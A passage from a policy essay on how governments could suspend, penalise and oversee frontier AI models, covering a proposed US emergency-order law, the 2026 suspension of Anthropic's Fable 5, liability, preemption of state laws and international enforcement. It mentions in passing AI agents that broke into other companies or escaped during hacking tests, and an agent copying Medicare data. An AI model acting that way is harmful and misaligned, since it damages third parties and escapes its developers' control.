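4. A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but needs a new finding each time.
5. The company can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which can set it aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful. The order stays in force during the case unless the court decides otherwise.

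An emergency order can be narrow, for example by stopping a model from running hacking tools while leaving its other functions available. This makes it more credible than a power to shut everything down.

The fine for defying an order is $10 million a day. A model that earned half of the hypothetical developer's revenue would bring in about $68 million a day, so the company could pay the fine and probably still profit by keeping the model running. The stronger deterrents are a court injunction and up to 10 years in prison for anyone who wilfully breaks the order.

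The bill weakens its evidence requirements by leaving "adequate evidence" undefined and letting the Secretary choose the officer who conducts the hearing. The Secretary must also prepare a technical assessment before making a finding, but only if the department has published methods for one, so a Secretary can avoid the assessment by not publishing any. Congress could fix this by requiring the department to publish methods within a year.

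### A false alarm and a copied model

If the Secretary suspended a model that turned out to be harmless, a 45-day suspension would cost the developer about $3.1 billion, at $68 million a day. The developer could ask for the order to be rescinded, but the Secretary who issued it would also decide the request. The answer could take up to 14 days, by which time the developer would have lost about $960 million.

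A 45-day suspension that cost $3.1 billion would be worthwhile if it removed more than a 3% chance of a $100 billion accident. The word "imminent" suggests the chance should be higher than 3%, though the bill doesn't give a number. The true cost of a false alarm may also be lower than $3.1 billion, because many customers would switch to a rival's model.

The more serious problem is that the company might never get to court. Except for certain constitutional claims, no judge can review a provisional order until a final order exists. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse after 45 days, there would be no final order to challenge. The bill does forbid a second provisional order on the same facts, so a hostile Secretary couldn't keep issuing them indefinitely.

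The emergency order works poorly against a model that has already spread. It binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows of the order and acts together with them. It also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. But it wouldn't bind a stranger who had already downloaded the weights or a thief who had stolen them, because neither is acting together with the developer.

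Suspending the developer's own version could even make things worse. If criminals have a copy without safety filters, hospitals and software companies may need the filtered version to find their own security flaws before the criminals do. In that case, the Secretary would do better to restrict new uses of the model and warn likely victims. For open-weight models, an emergency order is useful mainly between training and publication.

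### Who suspended Claude Fable 5, and how

The US government has already taken a popular model offline without any such law. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably screen users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone to comply, as Tech Policy Press reported.

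Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days later, according to DW. Fable 5 returned the next day, so *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) counts 19 days. While the controls were in force, the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the legal basis for the order, which was an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence to export something. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce regularly sends such letters about chip exports to China, but calls this one's breadth unprecedented.

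The letter applied to every foreign national, but the regulation it cited covers military-intelligence users from particular countries, including China and Russia. It is also doubtful that using a chatbot counts as an export. A user sends a question and receives an answer without seeing the model's weights, and the bureau had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. Commerce could reply that access lets foreign rivals copy the model through distillation. But Harvard Law Review points out that engineers can also reconstruct source code from finished software, and the export rules don't treat giving a foreigner finished software inside the United States as an export. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

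According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the danger. The company said officials had described, only verbally, a way around the model's safeguards that amounted to asking it to read some software and fix the flaws. Anthropic said the demonstration had found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had billions of dollars at stake, so its account needs checking, but the government published no evidence against it.

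Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* gives the argument for the government, which is that if officials believed foreigners could unlock dangerous hacking abilities, it was prudent to stop access first and settle the technical questions later. That is a good argument for a suspension of a few days but a weaker one for 18 days, especially as the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that no other agencies had formally reviewed the decision and that none had to (S&P Global, 2026).

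When the controls ended, Anthropic promised to give federal testers its frontier models before release and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for how serious a safeguard failure is (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). These are sensible promises, but the public can't tell whether Anthropic made them because they reduce risk or because it wanted its models back online.

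### A voluntary review with an implied threat

Earlier in June, President Trump had signed the executive order behind the White House's evaluation framework. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an earlier draft would have given the government 90 days with each model instead of 30. Models qualify based on a classified benchmark. The order expressly disclaims any power to require a licence. The R Street Institute argues that the Fable 5 suspension imposed the approval requirement the order had disclaimed, with even less process.

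Participation is still formally voluntary, but a developer that declines now knows officials may find another way to stop its model. It also can't predict their decision, because the White House has kept the completed framework secret. CBS News found that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review or say whether one took place.

Keeping the AI review framework secret favours large companies. A small company could spend months building a model without knowing what would trigger a review. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition of groups from the left and right wants the framework published, and that the government largely left open-source developers out of its preview.

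De Mooy suggests a reasonable compromise based on older export rules. Under those rules, the government published the strength of encryption that required a licence but kept its methods of assessment secret. The White House could similarly publish the abilities that trigger a review and keep the test questions classified.

### Abuse and free speech

Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous weapons. People could easily suspect that the Fable 5 order was partly a punishment. No public evidence proves this, but the public can't rule it out because the order was a secret letter to a single company.

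The Cato Institute also worries that officials could use a shutdown power to censor models whose answers they dislike. American courts haven't settled how far free speech law protects a model's output. Early in a case about a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined in 2025 to treat a chatbot's words as protected speech. Even if the output itself isn't protected, the government can't lawfully shut down a company in retaliation for its political views.

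The FRONTIER Act only partly addresses this. Its exception for constitutional claims covers arguments that the law, or the Secretary's authority under it, is unconstitutional. It might not cover a company's claim that a particular order punished its speech. Courts tend to read limits on such claims narrowly when constitutional rights are at stake, but Congress could add this claim to the exception.

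Requiring a judge's approval before every order, as the Cato Institute wants, could waste hours in an emergency. Under US surveillance law, the attorney general can start monitoring a suspected foreign agent in an emergency without a court order, but must apply to a judge within seven days. The same rule for AI would be a useful compromise. The Secretary could stop a dangerous model immediately but would have to justify the decision to a judge within a week.

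The bill would also make emergency orders the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This protection is valuable but has a large gap, because officials could avoid it by giving a different reason, such as foreign access to sensitive technology, which is roughly what Commerce did in June. To prevent another Fable 5 suspension, Congress would have to extend the rule to any restriction based on a model's dangerous abilities, whatever the official reason.

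### Lawsuits by victims

Victims can sue even when a regulator is too busy or too timid to act. Crowell & Moring reports that two bills would let victims sue the developers and operators of AI agents over hacking. Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act in the House, and senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act. Either bill could help close the gap the Cato Institute identified for agents that a company never sold, like the ones that attacked Hugging Face.

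The effect of such a law depends heavily on whether the victim has to prove carelessness. Suppose a developer takes every reasonable precaution with a hacking test, but a 1% chance remains that its agents will escape and do $500 million of damage. Under a negligence rule, the developer owes nothing, so it has no financial reason to ask whether the test is worth the risk. Under strict liability, it pays for the damage anyway, so each test has an expected cost of $5 million, and the developer will skip tests that are worth less than that to it.

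Strict liability can be unfair to a company whose customer deliberately misuses a model, but that objection is weak when the company's own agents attack a stranger during a test it chose to run. Without strict liability, the victim would have to prove carelessness, which would be very hard because most of the evidence is in the developer's logs.

Neither rule solves the problem of harm that exceeds a company's assets. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed making companies pay for the risk they took after a near miss, while they still have money. A court would award the victim of a small accident ordinary compensation plus punitive damages for the much larger accident that could have happened.

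For example, suppose an agent does $10 million of damage in an incident that had a 1% chance of becoming a $100 billion catastrophe. A developer worth $20 billion would leave $80 billion of the catastrophe's damage unpaid. Of every 100 such incidents, 99 would be near misses, so punitive damages of about $808 million in each would make up for the missing $80 billion.

This is a clever solution, but American courts might not allow it. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and this one would be about 81 times. However, in 1993 the Court upheld an award 526 times the actual damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more harm. A jury would also have to estimate the chance of catastrophe. If it estimated 0.1% instead of 1%, the damages would fall to about $80 million.

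Near misses sometimes cause too little damage for anyone to sue over. When an OpenAI agent copied aggregated Medicare statistics in Australia, for instance, the financial loss was probably small. If the first serious accident is the catastrophe itself, there will be no earlier lawsuit in which a court could make the developer pay for that risk.

### Insurance

Weil also favoured requiring developers to carry liability insurance. This makes more money available to victims, and because insurers have to pay for accidents, they have a reason to inspect developers and charge careless ones higher premiums. But if insurers can't inspect properly, insurance can make developers less careful, because they no longer bear the full cost of their mistakes.

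Nuclear power is the closest precedent. The US requires the owner of each large reactor to buy $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all the reactors pay up to about $166 million per reactor, which brings the total available to about $16 billion. Sharing the cost gives each owner a reason to care about the others' safety. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the owners set up an organisation that inspects one another's plants.

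If six frontier developers each agreed to contribute up to $5 billion after a catastrophe, victims could collect up to $30 billion. That is more than many single companies could pay, but less than a third of the damage from a $100 billion accident. Nuclear law also caps reactor owners' liability at the amount in their pool, and copying that cap would remove any financial reason for AI developers to prevent damage above $30 billion.

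Private insurers would struggle to set a price because they have no record of catastrophic AI accidents to work from. If the annual chance of a $30 billion claim were 0.1%, a fair premium would be $30 million a year, while at 2% it would be $600 million. Many insurers would probably refuse to offer cover or exclude catastrophes from the policy. A law requiring cover that nobody sells would effectively ban frontier development, so Congress would have to require only the cover that insurers offer or have the government insure part of the risk, as it has for terrorism since 2002.

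## Which government makes and enforces the rules

Under the US Constitution, federal law overrides state law when the two conflict. Lawyers call this preemption, and Congress can decide how far it goes. It can set a federal *floor*, which allows stricter state rules, or a *ceiling*, which blocks them.

From January 2027, New York will require developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. The Great American AI Act, the June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, would have allowed 15 days unless someone was in imminent danger, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

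| State rule | Deadline under a federal floor | Deadline under a federal ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 72 hours (New York) | 4 March | 16 March |
| 30 days (an imagined state) | 16 March | 16 March |
| None | 16 March | 16 March |

If Congress doesn't say whether its law overrides state law, a court asks whether a company can obey both and whether the state law obstructs Congress's purpose. A company could meet both the 15-day federal deadline and New York's 72-hour deadline by reporting within 72 hours, so New York's rule would probably survive. The company could still argue that Congress chose 15 days to prevent hasty reports.

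### Attempts to override the states

The first major attempt to preempt state AI laws included no federal rules to replace them. In 2025, the House's budget bill would have stopped states from enforcing laws on "artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems" for ten years (quoted in Hung, 2026). Developers would have had no duties specific to frontier AI anywhere in the United States. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Supporters then tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill, but that also failed.

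President Trump then used his existing powers to sign Executive Order 14365 in December 2025. The order created the task force to sue states and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. It also gave the Federal Trade Commission 90 days to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state AI laws (Moriarty, 2026, *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*). The commission published a proposal on 1 July, more than three months late.

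FTC (2026) used Colorado's AI Act, a law against discrimination by AI systems, as its example. It argued that a company deceives customers if a state law pushes it to alter its model's answers and it still sells the model as accurate. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* explains that federal law then overrides the state law, because a state can't make a company break federal law. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, replied that complying with a consumer protection law is not deceptive. EFF (2026), a digital rights group, argued that the FTC can't override state laws that Congress has left in place.

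The objections seem stronger than the theory, because a company that told customers about the change would deceive nobody and could obey both laws. The theory would also have little effect on the frontier laws, which mostly require plans and reports rather than changes to a model's answers.

Pressure has done more than legal arguments to weaken state AI laws. xAI sued over Colorado's law, and the Justice Department joined the suit in April. The governor signed a weaker replacement in May, before any court had ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The suit may not have been decisive, because he had expressed reservations about the original law when he signed it.

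A White House letter may have been enough to stop a bill in Utah. Doug Fiefia's HB 286 would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, and would have let whistleblowers sue. It cleared a House committee without dissent. Broadband Breakfast reports that on 12 February the White House told the state Senate's majority leader it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", and that the bill died in the Senate. Keith writes that Fiefia withdrew it and will bring it back next session. Opposing the White House doesn't seem to have hurt him with Republican voters, who chose him over a sitting state senator in June by 69.5% to 30.5%.

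### From a freeze to a floor

The Great American AI Act would have created federal duties in exchange for preempting some state laws. It would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but states could still have regulated how people use them. Representative Lori Trahan's office said the California, New York and Illinois frontier AI laws would be "federalized", but Roll Call noted that the draft did not distinguish this from preemption.

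Development and use are hard to separate. If a state forbids chatbots from having sexual conversations with children, a company might comply by retraining its model, then argue in court that the state was regulating development. In June, 203 state legislators from 42 states, including Fiefia, warned that the industry would use the clause this way. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought the draft was the best federal safety framework anyone had proposed, but harmful on balance because of its preemption (Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*). The leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI, including Ted Lieu, said the draft couldn't even serve as a basis for productive dialogue (Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*).

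The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, is narrower. Section 9 would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws, regulate businesses that use AI, protect minors, and set rules for their own agencies. But the ban has no end date, whereas the June freeze would have expired after three years.

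The U.S. House of Representatives text doesn't define "new". SB 53 would survive if the word means obligations that states create after the Act passes, but much of it would be preempted if the word means anything beyond the federal requirements. The Office of Rep. Trahan said in July that the clause was aimed at the three state laws. Under the second reading, the ban on state rules would take effect immediately, but large developers would have a year to publish a federal framework, so for up to a year neither government could make them publish one. Congress could avoid this by keeping each state duty in force until the matching federal duty begins.

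Section 9's three areas don't obviously include a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, like the one in California's vetoed SB 1047. Read literally, the bill might stop a state from requiring a report about a dangerous model but not from banning its release. It is hard to believe that the sponsors intended this result, though a court might find another reason to strike down the ban.

On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that would set a floor instead, overriding state laws that are less protective than the bill and keeping those that are more protective. Broadband Breakfast reports that she had not released the full text ten days later. According to Lau and colleagues, the revision would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte,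 had not agreed to the changes.

### The case for one rulebook

Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) points to online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages but restrict the personal data they could use to do it. States could also adopt different definitions of an AI product. He worries most about small businesses, which might leave states where compliance is too difficult.

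Frontier developers can bear the cost more easily. Even ten separate $1 million audits would take only 2% of revenue from a company earning $500 million a year. But auditors are scarce, and auditing the same safety framework ten times would waste their time. States could solve much of this problem without Congress by accepting one another's audits.

A stronger argument is that one state's rule can bind the whole country. A company won't train a separate frontier model for each state, so if California required a change to the model itself, Texans would get the changed model without having voted for the legislators who required the change. Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican who backed the June draft, also feared that fifty different laws would put America behind China, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*.

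CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue he expects from companies adopting AI faster. The federal government collects roughly 17% of national output in taxes, so that revenue implies around $3.3 trillion of additional output. If the effect on adoption were half as large, the budget benefit would fall to about $320 billion.

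The estimate rests on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity, and no independent group produced it. It also covers state AI laws in general, and very few of the 131 that Wagener counted as enacted in 2025 bind frontier developers. A hospital deciding whether to buy an AI system might well care about state rules on medical AI, but it is unlikely to care how quickly OpenAI must tell New York about a break-in. So even if the $600 billion figure were right, it would be a poor guide to the gains from preempting the frontier laws.

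### The case for state experiment

Fiefia calls the states "laboratories of democracy", and the frontier laws are a fair example. The FRONTIER Act's safety frameworks resemble California's, and its compliance audits resemble those in Illinois. Fiefia also objects to the three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI". When legislators began drafting SB 53 in early 2025, no AI agent had yet broken into another company during a test. A legislature that meets every year can respond to such an event while Congress is still debating.

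States can compare their results to learn which reporting rules produce useful reports and which audits find problems, but not which law best prevents a catastrophe, because catastrophes are too rare and the same models are sold in every state. Fiefia accepts that the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but wants states to keep control of matters such as children's safety, deepfakes and fraud.

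A better reason to keep the states involved is to have several enforcers. California sued OpenAI in November, when no federal agency had a frontier law to enforce. The FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general who opt in sue over violations of the federal rules. But under its section on IVOs, a state's case would stop if the US attorney general sued over the same violation. It would resume only if the federal case ended without a binding decision. A federal official who wanted to protect a company could block the state's case by suing the company and settling cheaply. Congress could prevent this by letting the state object to the settlement before a judge approves it.

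If Congress matched the strongest state protections, as Butler wants, states would have little left to add, and courts could settle the remaining conflicts as they usually do. This seems the best long-term answer for catastrophic risk. But until a federal regulator exists and has staff, a federal ceiling on state rules would remove working state laws before federal enforcement was ready to replace them.

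### Who decides which law is stricter

A federal floor is easy to apply when two rules differ only in a number, as with 72 hours and 15 days. It is harder to apply when each rule is stricter in a different way. Suppose a federal law requires a detailed report within 15 days and a state requires a single paragraph within 72 hours. The state's report would arrive sooner but contain less information. Or suppose a state requires an audit every two years by an auditor it picks at random, while federal law requires one every year by an auditor the company picks. Given the results of the Gujarat experiment, many people would prefer the state's version, but a company could plausibly call it weaker because it requires fewer audits.

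Courts could decide, though a case might take years and judges in different states might disagree. A federal agency would be faster but might reverse its decisions with each new president. Under the Clean Air Act, California can set its own car emission standards if they are at least as protective overall as the federal ones and the Environmental Protection Agency grants a waiver. The agency withdrew part of a waiver in 2019 under Trump and restored it in 2022 under Biden. In 2025 Congress and Trump revoked several other waivers. Carmakers need years to design a car, but both the minimum and maximum standards they faced kept changing.

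More simply, Congress could skip comparing the laws and let every state requirement stand unless a company can't obey both it and federal law. The company with two reporting rules would send New York a paragraph within 72 hours and the federal government a full report within 15 days. Requirements would pile up, which Schruers wants to avoid, but a shared filing system would remove some of the duplication by letting one report satisfy every government that asked for the same information.

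### What the November election changed

Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44. Republicans could not pass broad preemption when they controlled Congress and the White House, and *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) argued in June that it would need support from both parties. Congress now looks very unlikely to cap state AI rules before 2029 without also setting strong federal ones.

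A strong federal law with a floor isn't assured either. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, so Democrats would have to win over at least four Republicans. To override a veto with every member voting, they would need 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives. The industry and many Republicans also hoped to gain preemption from a deal. Trahan's floor removes most of it while keeping the new duties, so Republicans have less reason to agree. None of the three speakers at the Washington panel on 1 December was confident of a comprehensive law within a year.

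The states may therefore matter more in 2027 than they did this year. Democrats took full control of government in six more states and will have a majority of governors for the first time since 2011. They also won attorney general's offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. A new attorney general can investigate a developer under consumer protection law, as California's attorney general did, without waiting for new legislation.

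### Companies abroad

A government can easily punish a company that has offices, staff or bank accounts in its territory. Otherwise it may struggle to collect a fine. In 2024 the Dutch privacy regulator fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, €30.5 million. The company replied that it had no business or customers in the EU and that the decision was unenforceable.

Control over access to its market gives a government more leverage. In 2023 Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there, then restored it about four weeks later after adding privacy information and an age check. The EU AI Act also relies on market access. It requires most foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU, so that officials have someone to deal with.

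How much a government can demand depends on what its market is worth. A developer that earns $10 billion a year in Europe and $500 million in Australia would accept a European rule that cost $600 million a year to follow, but it would be better off leaving Australia than following the same rule there. But if it already followed the rule in Europe, complying in Australia might cost only a few million more. Australia will therefore have the most influence if its planned AI Standards largely match European ones and add only what it needs, such as prompt warnings to Australian victims.

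Even the EU can't assume that a company will offer its models there. In 2024 Meta withheld from Europe new models that could handle images, blaming unpredictable regulation. And excluding OpenAI from the Australian market would not have stopped its agent from getting into the Medicare portal.

The United States could also use chip exports to enforce AI rules abroad, because American companies design most of the best AI chips. Lau and colleagues report that on 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese developers from evading chip controls by renting restricted chips in overseas data centres. Current controls are meant to slow China's progress, but an export licence could also require a buyer to report incidents or allow inspections. Such a requirement would work only if the US government were willing to stop sales. In December 2025 the administration allowed Nvidia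 to sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May it had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, though none had shipped.

### Open-weight models that have already spread

In January 2025 Italy's regulator ordered the Chinese developer DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. DeepSeek had told the regulator that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. Its app disappeared from Italian app stores, but anyone in Italy could still download the weights of its models, and companies elsewhere already offered the models on their own servers.

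A government can't recall those copies, but it can regulate some of the businesses that distribute or run them. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek's V3 model takes up about 671 gigabytes, which is far too much for a laptop but fits on a server with eight high-end chips. A government could order websites to remove the files, order cloud companies to stop running the model, and require cloud companies to check who their large customers are.

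This would stop careless users more than determined ones. At $2 per chip an hour, eight chips cost less than $400 a day, which a criminal gang can afford, and the gang would need only one cloud company in an uncooperative country to rent them from. Smaller distilled models can also run on an ordinary computer. Once a dangerous open model is published, enforcement mainly gives defenders more time. Only the government of the country where the developer works has real power over the model, and only before the weights are public.

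### China's enforcement

China's government makes and enforces the rules for several leading open-weight developers. It has had binding rules for generative AI services offered to the public since August 2023, although American opponents of regulation sometimes assume that Chinese companies have no rules to follow. Developers of services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, said that 302 services had registered by the end of 2024.

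The regulator also enforces its rules. In June 2025 it reported that, in the first stage of a campaign against AI misuse, officials had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products that broke the rules, removed over 960,000 pieces of illegal or harmful content and acted against about 3,700 accounts. Outsiders can't check these government figures, but they suggest far more enforcement against AI products than any Western government has carried out.

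Most of this effort has little to do with catastrophic risk. The campaign targeted things like face-swapping tools, fake news and unregistered services, and the security assessments give a lot of weight to political content. The 2023 rules also exempt companies that develop AI without offering it to the public in China, so they wouldn't cover an agent that escaped during an internal test. China clearly could make its developers test for dangerous abilities, but it may not want to. It would probably be more willing if American developers had to do the same.

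### What an international body could add

After President Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the White House announced a continuing dialogue between the two countries and a channel for discussing AI incidents, Axios reported. If a Chinese company's AI agent broke into an American hospital, officials in Washington could use the channel to ask Beijing to have the company stop it, instead of guessing whether the attack was deliberate. But the channel doesn't oblige either government to answer truthfully, and neither can inspect the other's developers.

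Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 set up after the 2008 financial crisis and which Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, once chaired. That board publishes a list of banks whose failure would endanger the world economy, and national regulators then make those banks hold more capital. The board itself can't fine a bank or bind a government. If Canada's board worked similarly, it could list the most important frontier developers, recommend common tests and reporting deadlines, and publicly review whether each country applied them.

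Common tests would save developers from repeating work and make it harder for a company to seek out the most lenient country. A shared incident system might also have helped Australia, because the board could have used a list of the right contact in each country to pass on OpenAI's warning about the Medicare portal within hours.

Governments that agreed to limit dangerous training would need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check nuclear sites and whose governing board can refer violations to the UN Security Council. The agency can't punish a country itself, and any permanent member of the Council, including the United States and China, can veto a penalty. Inspections could still help keep an agreement going by exposing cheating quickly, and evaluators embedded in AI companies might do the same for an agreement among those companies.

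Uuk reports that the EU is pursuing global rules through the G7, the G20 and the UN, and hopes the American election will make an agreement easier. Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, said working with Congress offered an opportunity but would take time. Congress can pass laws and fund a regulator, but only the US president can negotiate a treaty, and Trump will hold office until January 2029.
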